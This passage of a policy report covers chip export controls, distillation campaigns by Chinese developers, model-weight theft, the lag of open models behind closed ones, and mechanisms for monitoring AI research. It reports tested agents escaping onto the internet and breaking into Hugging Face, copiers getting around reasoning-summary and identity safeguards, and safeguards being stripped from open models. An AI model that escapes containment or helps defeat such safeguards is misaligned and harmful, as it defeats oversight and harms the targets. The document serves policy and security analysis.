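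The location check depends on a key stored in the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could use another machine in the approved country to respond in the chip's place. A chip that is switched off doesn't respond, and Huang told the Senate that customers often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months. A missing response would therefore need to trigger an inspection, and Megaspeed's refusals suggest that inspectors would need legal power to enter. A location check also can't identify a remote user, so a chip in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

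Congress is considering whether to require such checks. The Chip Security Act, as senators introduced it in 2025, would require exporters to build location verification into controlled chips and report signs of diversion. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China. Both bills have bipartisan support, The Korea Times reports, but neither had become law by early December 2026. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and propose a worldwide registry that would record each chip's owner from the factory onwards. They acknowledge that many of the hardware mechanisms in their plan are not ready to deploy.

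Location checks seem worth having despite these weaknesses, because they cost little per chip and would catch the simplest kind of diversion. They would not affect the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China, which would matter less only as they aged.

### Running automated researchers

If the 10,000-chip project lost nine-tenths of its chips, its training would suffer far more than its use of a finished model. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take nearly ten months on the remaining 1,000 chips instead of 29 days, and the resulting model might be out of date before the run ended. But if a model that can do AI research runs on eight chips, the project could still run 125 copies, down from 1,250. Each copy can work on several tasks at once, and a team of 125 is still large by the standards of most research groups.

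Chip controls therefore slow automated research roughly in proportion to the chips they remove, but the research remains possible for anyone who still has more than a handful of chips.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but memory speed often limits inference. The H200's memory is about 40 per cent faster than the H100's, so licensed H200 sales added more capacity to run automated AI researchers than H100-equivalents suggest. Because inference often depends on fast memory, the control on high-bandwidth memory may be the most useful American rule against automated research in China. It restricts the production of chips for both inference and training, and smuggling finished Nvidia chips does little to help Huawei build its own.

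The new rental rule could be counterproductive. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training models at home and running them abroad. If AI does most of the research, running models abroad would give these developers additional research labour.

### Did the controls buy time?

The first argument that export controls have constrained Chinese AI is that China's companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute, even though the country has a large AI industry and plenty of money. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that equipment controls make it more expensive for China to produce chips at scale, and that buggy, poorly documented software makes Chinese chips harder to use. It predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

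A reduction in compute can be roughly converted into a delay. The compute in new AI chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If Chinese compute grows at a similar rate, an actor with half the compute it would otherwise have is about nine months behind, and one with a quarter is about 18 months behind. On Epoch AI's median estimate, stopping all smuggling through 2025 would have removed a third of China's compute. By the same calculation, that would have set China back about five months. The delay in what models can do is probably shorter than the delay in chip supply, since a developer can compensate with better algorithms or copy from a rival, and Chinese open-weight models are only months behind on some tasks.

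Critics reply that the controls created the competitors they were meant to prevent. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) argues that Huawei and Cambricon may gain something that subsidies could never give them. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Huang has called conceding the Chinese market a disservice to the United States. He has an obvious interest in selling chips there, but the argument is serious. Buyers that can't get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's and help fix their software, which makes the chips easier for later buyers to use.

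The argument is stronger against chip controls alone than against the whole set of rules, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand if it can't get enough memory. Beijing's decision to hold back 600,000 H200s suggests that it would protect its chipmakers whatever Washington did, although it might have been less determined without three years of American restrictions.

The chip shortage may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the compute that Meta used for a comparable model, and it published its methods. American developers had reasons to economise too, so nobody knows how much of this DeepSeek would have done anyway. If the controls did speed up this work, they also helped small groups that no export rule can reach, because those groups can use the published methods. Estimates of China's compute don't include this effect.

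The effect of the controls is hard to measure because no one knows what would have happened in China without them. The Chinese government was already subsidising chipmakers before 2022, and China's share of world compute would probably have fallen somewhat anyway as American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The controls seem likely to have deprived Chinese developers of a good deal of compute and delayed them by at least several months, but any more exact estimate would be mostly guesswork. They did not slow the American companies, which have the most chips and have gone furthest in automating their research.

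## Case reports: copying and misusing models through hosted accounts

A developer that is short of chips can still benefit from the chips its rivals own. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through accounts, and customers can keep every answer they receive. Since February 2026, American companies and officials have accused eight Chinese developers of exploiting this on a very large scale. These cases are the best evidence so far on whether account controls can limit a capable and persistent actor, but most of the figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

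### What an account is good for

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal model-development infrastructure and advance its research on model design. SenseTime had Claude write the code for a distillation project, then launch and monitor the training runs. Of the ways to use a hosted model, this engineering and research work is the closest to AI R&D automation, but nobody has published an estimate of how much time it saved either company.

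Developers can also use a hosted model to grade the answers of a model they are training. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each answer, and many tasks have no answer key. For those tasks, a stronger model can score the answers against a list of criteria.

The third use is distillation. Step-by-step reasoning is especially useful for this because the model being trained can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and ended up with 10,750 examples for training a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

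### The February disclosure

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer.

DeepSeek ran the smallest campaign, with just over 150,000 exchanges. It asked Claude for reasoning on a wide range of tasks and used Claude as a grader. It also asked for inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges focused on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that use tools or operate a computer. MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges, mostly on coding and tool use.

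A single request from one of these campaigns could look harmless. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at the same few skills, and for accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. It then used IP addresses and other details of the requests to link the accounts to companies. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Some of Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

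Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect distillation and shared technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often, and began working to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. It did not say how much copying these measures had prevented.

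### Washington's response and the later cases

The same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a memo that it had seen evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" (Defense One, 2026). According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from. Google reported similar attempts on Gemini.

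The White House followed on 23 April with NSTM-4, a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office. Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" but named no companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists the memorandum's commitments: to share information with American developers, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, pointed out that the administration had promised only to explore such measures.

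In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) noted that he did not explain how the government knew. Anthropic's September report attributed about 190 million exchanges between March and July to five companies, including 151 million to Alibaba. Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training.

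Also in September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese developers. It named six companies and called distillation the "core" of their development strategies.

Moonshot did not answer Johnson's request for comment before he published, and Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI, did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the effect of the new safeguards in November. AsiaOne reports that at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. China later warned of countermeasures if America tried to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

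Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. Those terms justify closing an account, though they are hard to enforce against a company in China that buys access through a reseller.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible, list them publicly and authorise sanctions. A House committee approved it in April, but in mid-November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. A more modest bill from October would have a federal standards agency write guidance on distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

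It is uncertain whether a blacklist would deter anyone. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named. Anthropic attributes a campaign in the summer of 2026 to Zhipu. This is an imperfect test, because the listing concerned military work and not distillation.

### About 670 exchanges per account

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. A programmer using a coding agent could reach 670 in a few days of ordinary work. For the later cases, Anthropic gave the length of each period, so a rough daily rate can be calculated.

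| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,000 | 273 | 10 | 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

If Anthropic had limited every account to 100 exchanges a day, the accounts used by Moonshot, Xiaomi and Alibaba's spring campaign would still have been under the limit on average. At its peak, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Running that many would have been difficult but possible, since one reseller network had already run more than 20,000 at once. The limit would also have stopped many paying programmers before noon.

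A limit therefore works mainly by forcing a company to get more accounts, so its effect depends on how much each account costs. At $1 each, the additional 26,500 accounts would cost $26,500, which is trivial for a company of Alibaba's size. At $100 each, they would cost $2.65 million, which might make a manager reconsider.

Small groups may not need many accounts. One account making 100 exchanges a day could collect 5,000 answers in 50 days, as many as the Shanghai researchers used. A group that only wants help with its code has even less reason to exceed a limit. None of the published cases shows a rate limit stopping either kind of use.

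### Regional bans and identity checks

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so every campaign it reported took place despite this ban. Uren describes a large grey market that supplies Chinese customers with accounts, foreign phone numbers and ways to pay. Many customers are students, professors and hobbyists with no interest in distillation. Resellers often charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, partly because they exploit free credits and sell records of their customers' conversations.

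The ban may therefore have helped to create a new source of training data. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, which a company can do without an account. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect the conversations. The ban did not prevent copying by large companies. It may have reduced use somewhat, but nobody has counted the Chinese customers who gave up because of it.

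Identity checks should make rate limits more effective by making extra accounts more expensive. Anthropic can now require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Resellers have responded by using false documents and, in some cases, recruiting people in poor countries to pass the checks. Anthropic has not published how many accounts failed or how the checks affected grey-market prices. A rise in those prices would be good evidence that the checks work.

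Identity checks also do little to stop a motivated actor in a permitted country who uses a real name. The provider would have to ask what the customer is doing, as in the proposed checks on large customers who rent chips.

### Linking accounts and sharing indicators

Account linking has been the most useful measure for detecting copying. It let Anthropic see that thousands of apparently unrelated customers were working for one company, and ban them together. The evidence that linking and banning accounts reduced the copying is much weaker. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

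The totals for Alibaba also suggest that detection was late or incomplete. In a June letter to lawmakers, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. In its September report, it counted 151 million from May through July. Even if all the exchanges in the first count took place in May and early June, that leaves at least 122 million for the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day, up from 640,000 a day in the earlier period. Either Alibaba copied much faster after early June, or Anthropic at first missed a large part of the campaign.

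Forwarded customer requests are harder to detect than a developer's own prompts because they come from real people with varied problems and lack the repetition that exposed the February campaigns. Classifiers that look for any kind of AI research have similar trouble detecting the use of Claude as an engineer.

Sharing indicators between companies should help because copiers use the same suppliers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a list of bad accounts at one developer could expose several copiers at another. But Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that uncertainty over antitrust law was limiting sharing between companies, and recommends that the authorities say explicitly that it is allowed, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. So far, sharing has helped Anthropic confirm who was behind some campaigns, but nobody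 has shown that it reduced the campaigns' volume.

### Making the answers less useful

A developer can also answer a request but withhold the most valuable part. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Copiers tried to recover the full reasoning, and one laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests for doing so. Most failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked as the basis for a larger campaign. DeepSeek and Moonshot also found a way around the restriction, and Anthropic has since changed how it protects the reasoning.

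This at least partly worked, since most attempts failed, but it also deprives honest customers of a way to check how the model reached its answer. The American agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the responses to suspected copiers. A legitimate customer flagged by mistake would then get a worse answer without any warning, which could be dangerous in medicine or engineering.

A strong safeguard at one company moves much of the copying to the company with the weakest safeguard. The clearest case of a safeguard changing a copier's plans is Zhipu, which tried to copy Fable's skill at cyber tasks but gave up after finding that Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI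 and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

The best evidence of an actual delay comes from *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. It says that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which an anonymous person familiar with the matter attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation. But the model was planned to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the one Zhipu released that month instead, and a model of that size can be late for many reasons. The American rule on renting chips abroad also took effect in November. The source expected the rule to delay the release further, possibly into 2027, which will make the effect of the safeguards harder to isolate.

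The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimated they were 3 to 6 months behind the best American models, and thought a complete cut-off could increase the lag to 9 months. That would be an added delay of 3 to 6 months. This is an informal internal guess, but unlike outsiders, the researchers know how much they use distillation.

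### Release to vetted users first

Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and says it has seen no attempts to distill either. It did report attempts to distill the models that anyone could use, so the difference is encouraging. But it is weak evidence that restricting access helps, because Anthropic can report only the attempts it detected, and copiers had easier targets.

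If the developer vets people properly, staged release could keep even a small group from using the best model as a research assistant, because it does not depend on spotting unusual volume. The protection lasts until general release or until someone else publishes an equally good model. Until then, honest researchers outside the programme cannot use the model either. Uren similarly argues that the export controls the American government briefly imposed on Fable and Mythos would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped nearly everyone from using the models.

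### How much of the rivals' progress came from copying

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying engineering, algorithms, data and model design had mattered too. The published research supports part of each claim.

Distillation can work very well for a particular skill, and can beat a developer's own training methods. In DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model (2025), reinforcement learning brought a 32-billion-parameter base model to 47 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition, while training the same base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 brought it to 73 per cent. Gao and colleagues needed only 324 recorded sessions from stronger models to more than double an open-weight model's score on post-training tasks.

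Training on another model's answers works less well for copying all of its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but the imitations closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the copied answers did not cover well. Those small models were much weaker than today's Chinese models, which already have good general knowledge to build on. Even NSTM-4 states that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

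Copied answers are plentiful for post-training but far too few for pre-training, for which a developer still needs its own chips and data. If each exchange yields 2,000 tokens of usable text, the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure come to 32 billion tokens. INTELLECT-1, a small model by current standards, trained on about a trillion. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would supply only 0.3 billion tokens, though it may have taken much more from other companies or without being noticed.

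The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategies goes beyond the public evidence. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 that August. This may be a mistake, or the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models without saying so.

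For dangerous models, copying a single skill may matter more than overall progress. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. It published no figures for either finding. If the first finding is correct, filtering out dangerous questions would not be enough to protect a hosted model from this kind of copying.

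### Competitors as accusers

Developers everywhere, including Anthropic, use distillation. Anthropic describes it as a legitimate way for a company to make smaller, cheaper versions of its own models. The American companies also trained on other people's work, often without permission. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Critics see little difference between that conduct and what Anthropic accuses others of doing.

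The comparison is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic has been uniquely wronged. It is less relevant to safety, because a copy without safeguards is just as dangerous whether or not its maker behaved unfairly. Using stolen cards and false identities also goes beyond ordinary industry practice.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a more serious problem for the evidence. The company gains if the government restricts its rivals, and it chose which cases to publish. It has described how it linked accounts to companies, but outsiders cannot check the logs. OpenAI and Google support the general picture, but they have the same interest. An independent evaluator with confidential access to the logs could check the attributions and measure how quickly each campaign recovered after a ban.

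A rule against building competing models also protects incumbents, whether or not the competitor is dangerous. It could forbid a university from training a harmless model on Claude's answers, while someone willing to break rules would ignore it. A narrower rule could forbid removing safeguards or covertly collecting a model's reasoning, and still allow ordinary distillation.

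## Case reports: stolen and published model weights

A developer can stop a customer from using its model by banning their account, but it can't stop someone who holds the weights. According to Chan and colleagues, in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that the company was testing for hacking skill got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that the model was still on OpenAI's own servers, so once the company found out, it could switch the model off, encrypt it and restrict access to it. It could not have done this to a copy on someone else's machines.

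### What a copy is worth

A frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips to train but only a few to run, and running it also costs far less. RAND (2024), a report on weight security from the American research organisation, cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4 and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, someone who stole the weights could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for $78 million.

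A stolen model that can do AI research would be even more valuable. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of 20 experts from several countries. It warns that thieves could use such a model to build more powerful systems without first assembling a team of talented researchers. The stolen copy might be fairly harmless at first and become dangerous only after months or years of improvement.

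Barnett thinks that if a thief passed the weights to only a few people, governments might be able to stop further spread but could hardly verify that no other copies existed.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, attacks on suppliers and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

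- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4: standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those agencies.

The levels rest on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, but much less about states.

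The size of model weights helps the defender because it slows theft. One terabyte, about the size of a leading open model, takes a little over two hours to leave a data centre at one gigabit per second. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about three months, which gives security staff time to notice it. Even if a thief could compress the weights tenfold, the transfer would take nine days.

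Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it raised its security standard for Claude Opus 4. It intended the new standard to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not the most capable state programmes or sophisticated insiders. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues wrote that AI companies could not yet prevent well-resourced states from stealing weights, and that no commercial AI data centre was close to level 5. This is a think tank's assessment rather than a test result, but it is consistent with Anthropic's account of its own limits.

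Better protection seems affordable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a level 5 facility in which some connections physically let data flow only one way. Fist and colleagues cite RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a large one, using hardware already on sale. The larger sum is comparable to the cost of building one leading model.

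However, the design assumes finished models running on fixed software with limited connectivity, whereas automated research means constantly writing and running new software. A model that does AI research is therefore hard to keep in such a facility, and it is also an especially attractive target. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring isolated networks for some uses of these models. Clymer and colleagues want strong security in place before AI agents can rapidly improve themselves to catastrophic capabilities, and warn that most safety practices take over two years to prepare.

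### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counts one definite leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, but within about a week a copy was circulating publicly. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a Mistral model. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so no break-in was needed.

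The known thefts of secrets involve documents and conversations. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

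This short list is poor evidence that theft is rare. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by states and similar attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the security officials it consulted said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. A thief who wants the model for covert research also has good reason to keep the theft secret.

### Why ideas are harder to guard

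A cap on outgoing data does not protect an idea that someone can explain in a few sentences. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to such ideas. Developers can keep weights on a few servers where staff can use but not copy them, but new training methods are in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who works with them. Experts at the study's workshop said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. They rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

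A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to benefit from a stolen training method, which can then be applied to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences. A rival that had stolen this method before publication would not have gained a new model, but could have made every model it trained afterwards more useful. For a small group, the most useful secrets are probably cheap ways to improve existing models, which it could apply to downloaded weights. The distinction between weights and ideas becomes less important once a model can do research, because someone who steals its weights can use it to produce new ideas.

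The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people know the whole of any important method. Basic measures cost little, but at the two highest levels a company might need isolated rooms, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. Such secrecy also makes covert projects harder to discover, because whistleblowers are one of the few ways to find them, and employees who see only a fragment of a project are less able to recognise prohibited work and report it. Automated research could help keep a method secret by reducing the number of people who need to know it, though the agents' logs may record every step.

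### How far open models trail

Theft matters less if an equally good model is free to download. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's.

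Later measurements mostly give longer lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short cyber tasks but almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more results from the autumn, one for cyber skills and one for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

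| What the test measured | Lag of the best open model | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| General capability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
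| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The tests differ too much to show whether the gap is widening. Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models. AISI thinks its own set-up slightly underrated the open models. It also cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

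These results broadly support the earlier estimate, based on cyber tasks alone, that refusing someone an account with a leading developer delays them by four to seven months. That assumes they have enough chips to run the best open models. Someone with only a consumer graphics card would wait longer, though Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for such cards matched the frontier within a year. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes a general pattern in which the cost of reproducing a capability falls once a developer has demonstrated it, and more and more actors find it worth acquiring. On this account, access controls can only delay a capability's spread.

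A lag of a few months could still be valuable. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good ones. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a four-month lag would cover more than three years of progress at the earlier pace. Open developers might also speed up by using their own models for research, but some of their progress comes from distillation, which American companies are trying to stop.

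### Research skill and removable safeguards

The best evidence on how well open models can do AI research is the post-training work described earlier, where GLM-5.2 with specialised software outscored GPT-5.6 Sol. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. These results mainly concern engineering, and are much weaker evidence about whether an open model could choose a good research direction and pursue it for weeks. That ability matters more for a group that wants to go beyond existing models.

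A developer could train an open model to refuse to help with dangerous research, but AISI reports that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some cyber tasks, but not consistently enough to stop the testers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, although it may resist attempts to hijack it better than other Chinese open models do.

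Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model works better than training the model to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material about biological threats from the training data. The resulting models resisted substantial efforts to teach them the missing material, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. The same approach would be hard to apply to AI research, which depends on programming, mathematics and knowledge of machine learning. A model without those skills would be of little use to most customers.

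### Publish or withhold

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to the developer, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model later. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires, including work at AISI. Competition also lowers prices. AISI estimated that one long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

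Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to protect itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers such as criminal groups can change their tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

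The argument about power is harder to settle. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on governments and companies. If only one company had a model that could automate AI research, its lead might grow until nobody could restrain it. Publishing the weights would give everyone the same model, but the number of copies each group could run would depend on how many chips it had. If one copy needs eight chips, a group with eight can run one copy, while a company with a million can run 125,000. Publication would therefore help other large developers and governments keep up, but would do much less for universities and citizens' groups. It would also let any motivated actor who can afford eight chips run the model.

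For most current models, the known benefits seem a good reason to allow publication. A model that could carry out AI research with little human help is different because recipients could use it to build something more dangerous than the developer had tested, and nobody could take it back. Clymer and colleagues are unsure whether the spread of AI favours attackers or defenders. They recommend caution with models that can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities until society has shown it can withstand the resulting attacks. No developer has yet published such a model and observed the results, so the case for withholding one is based on argument.

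Some proposals fall between free publication and a ban. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, recommend tests that account for the risks specific to open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of their criteria, and most met none. A useful test of a model that might automate research would have to cover what people could make it do with further training, as well as how it behaves at release.

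Fist and colleagues want the American government to build a highly secure computing cluster to which companies could move their most sensitive weights. Evaluators could test models there with less risk of escape. If outside safety researchers could work there too, they would lose less when a company withholds a model, but the cluster would not help businesses that want to run their own copies.

Any such rule would have to apply to the developers who publish leading models. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews cover certain closed models and reportedly leave out open ones. GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek all come from China, so an American rule against publishing would not bind their developers. If a single developer published a model able to automate AI research, that ability would become widely available even if all the others held back.

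## Technical tests of monitoring and verification

Once anyone can download a model that does AI research, its developer can no longer control who uses it through account bans and secure servers. A government that wanted to restrict such research would have to detect it by checking what chips are doing, reading code and requests, or relying on people who know about a project. Scher sorts 28 mechanisms for this into four groups, which aim to uncover covert projects, monitor declared organisations, check how declared chips are used, and stop research-capable models, algorithms and data from spreading.

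Some of these mechanisms have been used for decades in other fields, while others are only proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave whistleblowing, espionage and periodic data-centre inspections its top rating for readiness, meaning only that they face no technical obstacle. In-house auditors got a middle rating. Automated auditors and monitoring hardware in chips got the lowest, which is for measures without a working prototype. Researchers have since built prototypes of some of the parts.

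| Method | How far tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | In use in finance | Few people may know about a project |
| Intelligence gathering | In use against weapons programmes | Small sites leave few traces |
| Auditors inside companies | In use in other industries; new in AI | They see only declared sites |
| Satellite searches for data centres | In use for large sites | Small or disguised sites |
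| Screening of requests to hosted models | In use for other prohibited topics | Models on private chips |
| Telling training from inference | Prototypes on one to eight chips | Research done through inference |
| Re-running work to identify the model | Prototypes | Undeclared work |
| AI review of research code | Idea; similar tools look for bugs | Code that the company withholds |
| Secure monitoring processors beside chips | Idea | Needs new, trusted hardware |

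### What power use gives away

During inference, a chip passes data forward through a model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed as an open question whether anyone could reliably tell the two apart from outside. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argued that cloud providers could roughly sort jobs using their billing data, but warned that good results on other kinds of supercomputing might not carry over to frontier AI.

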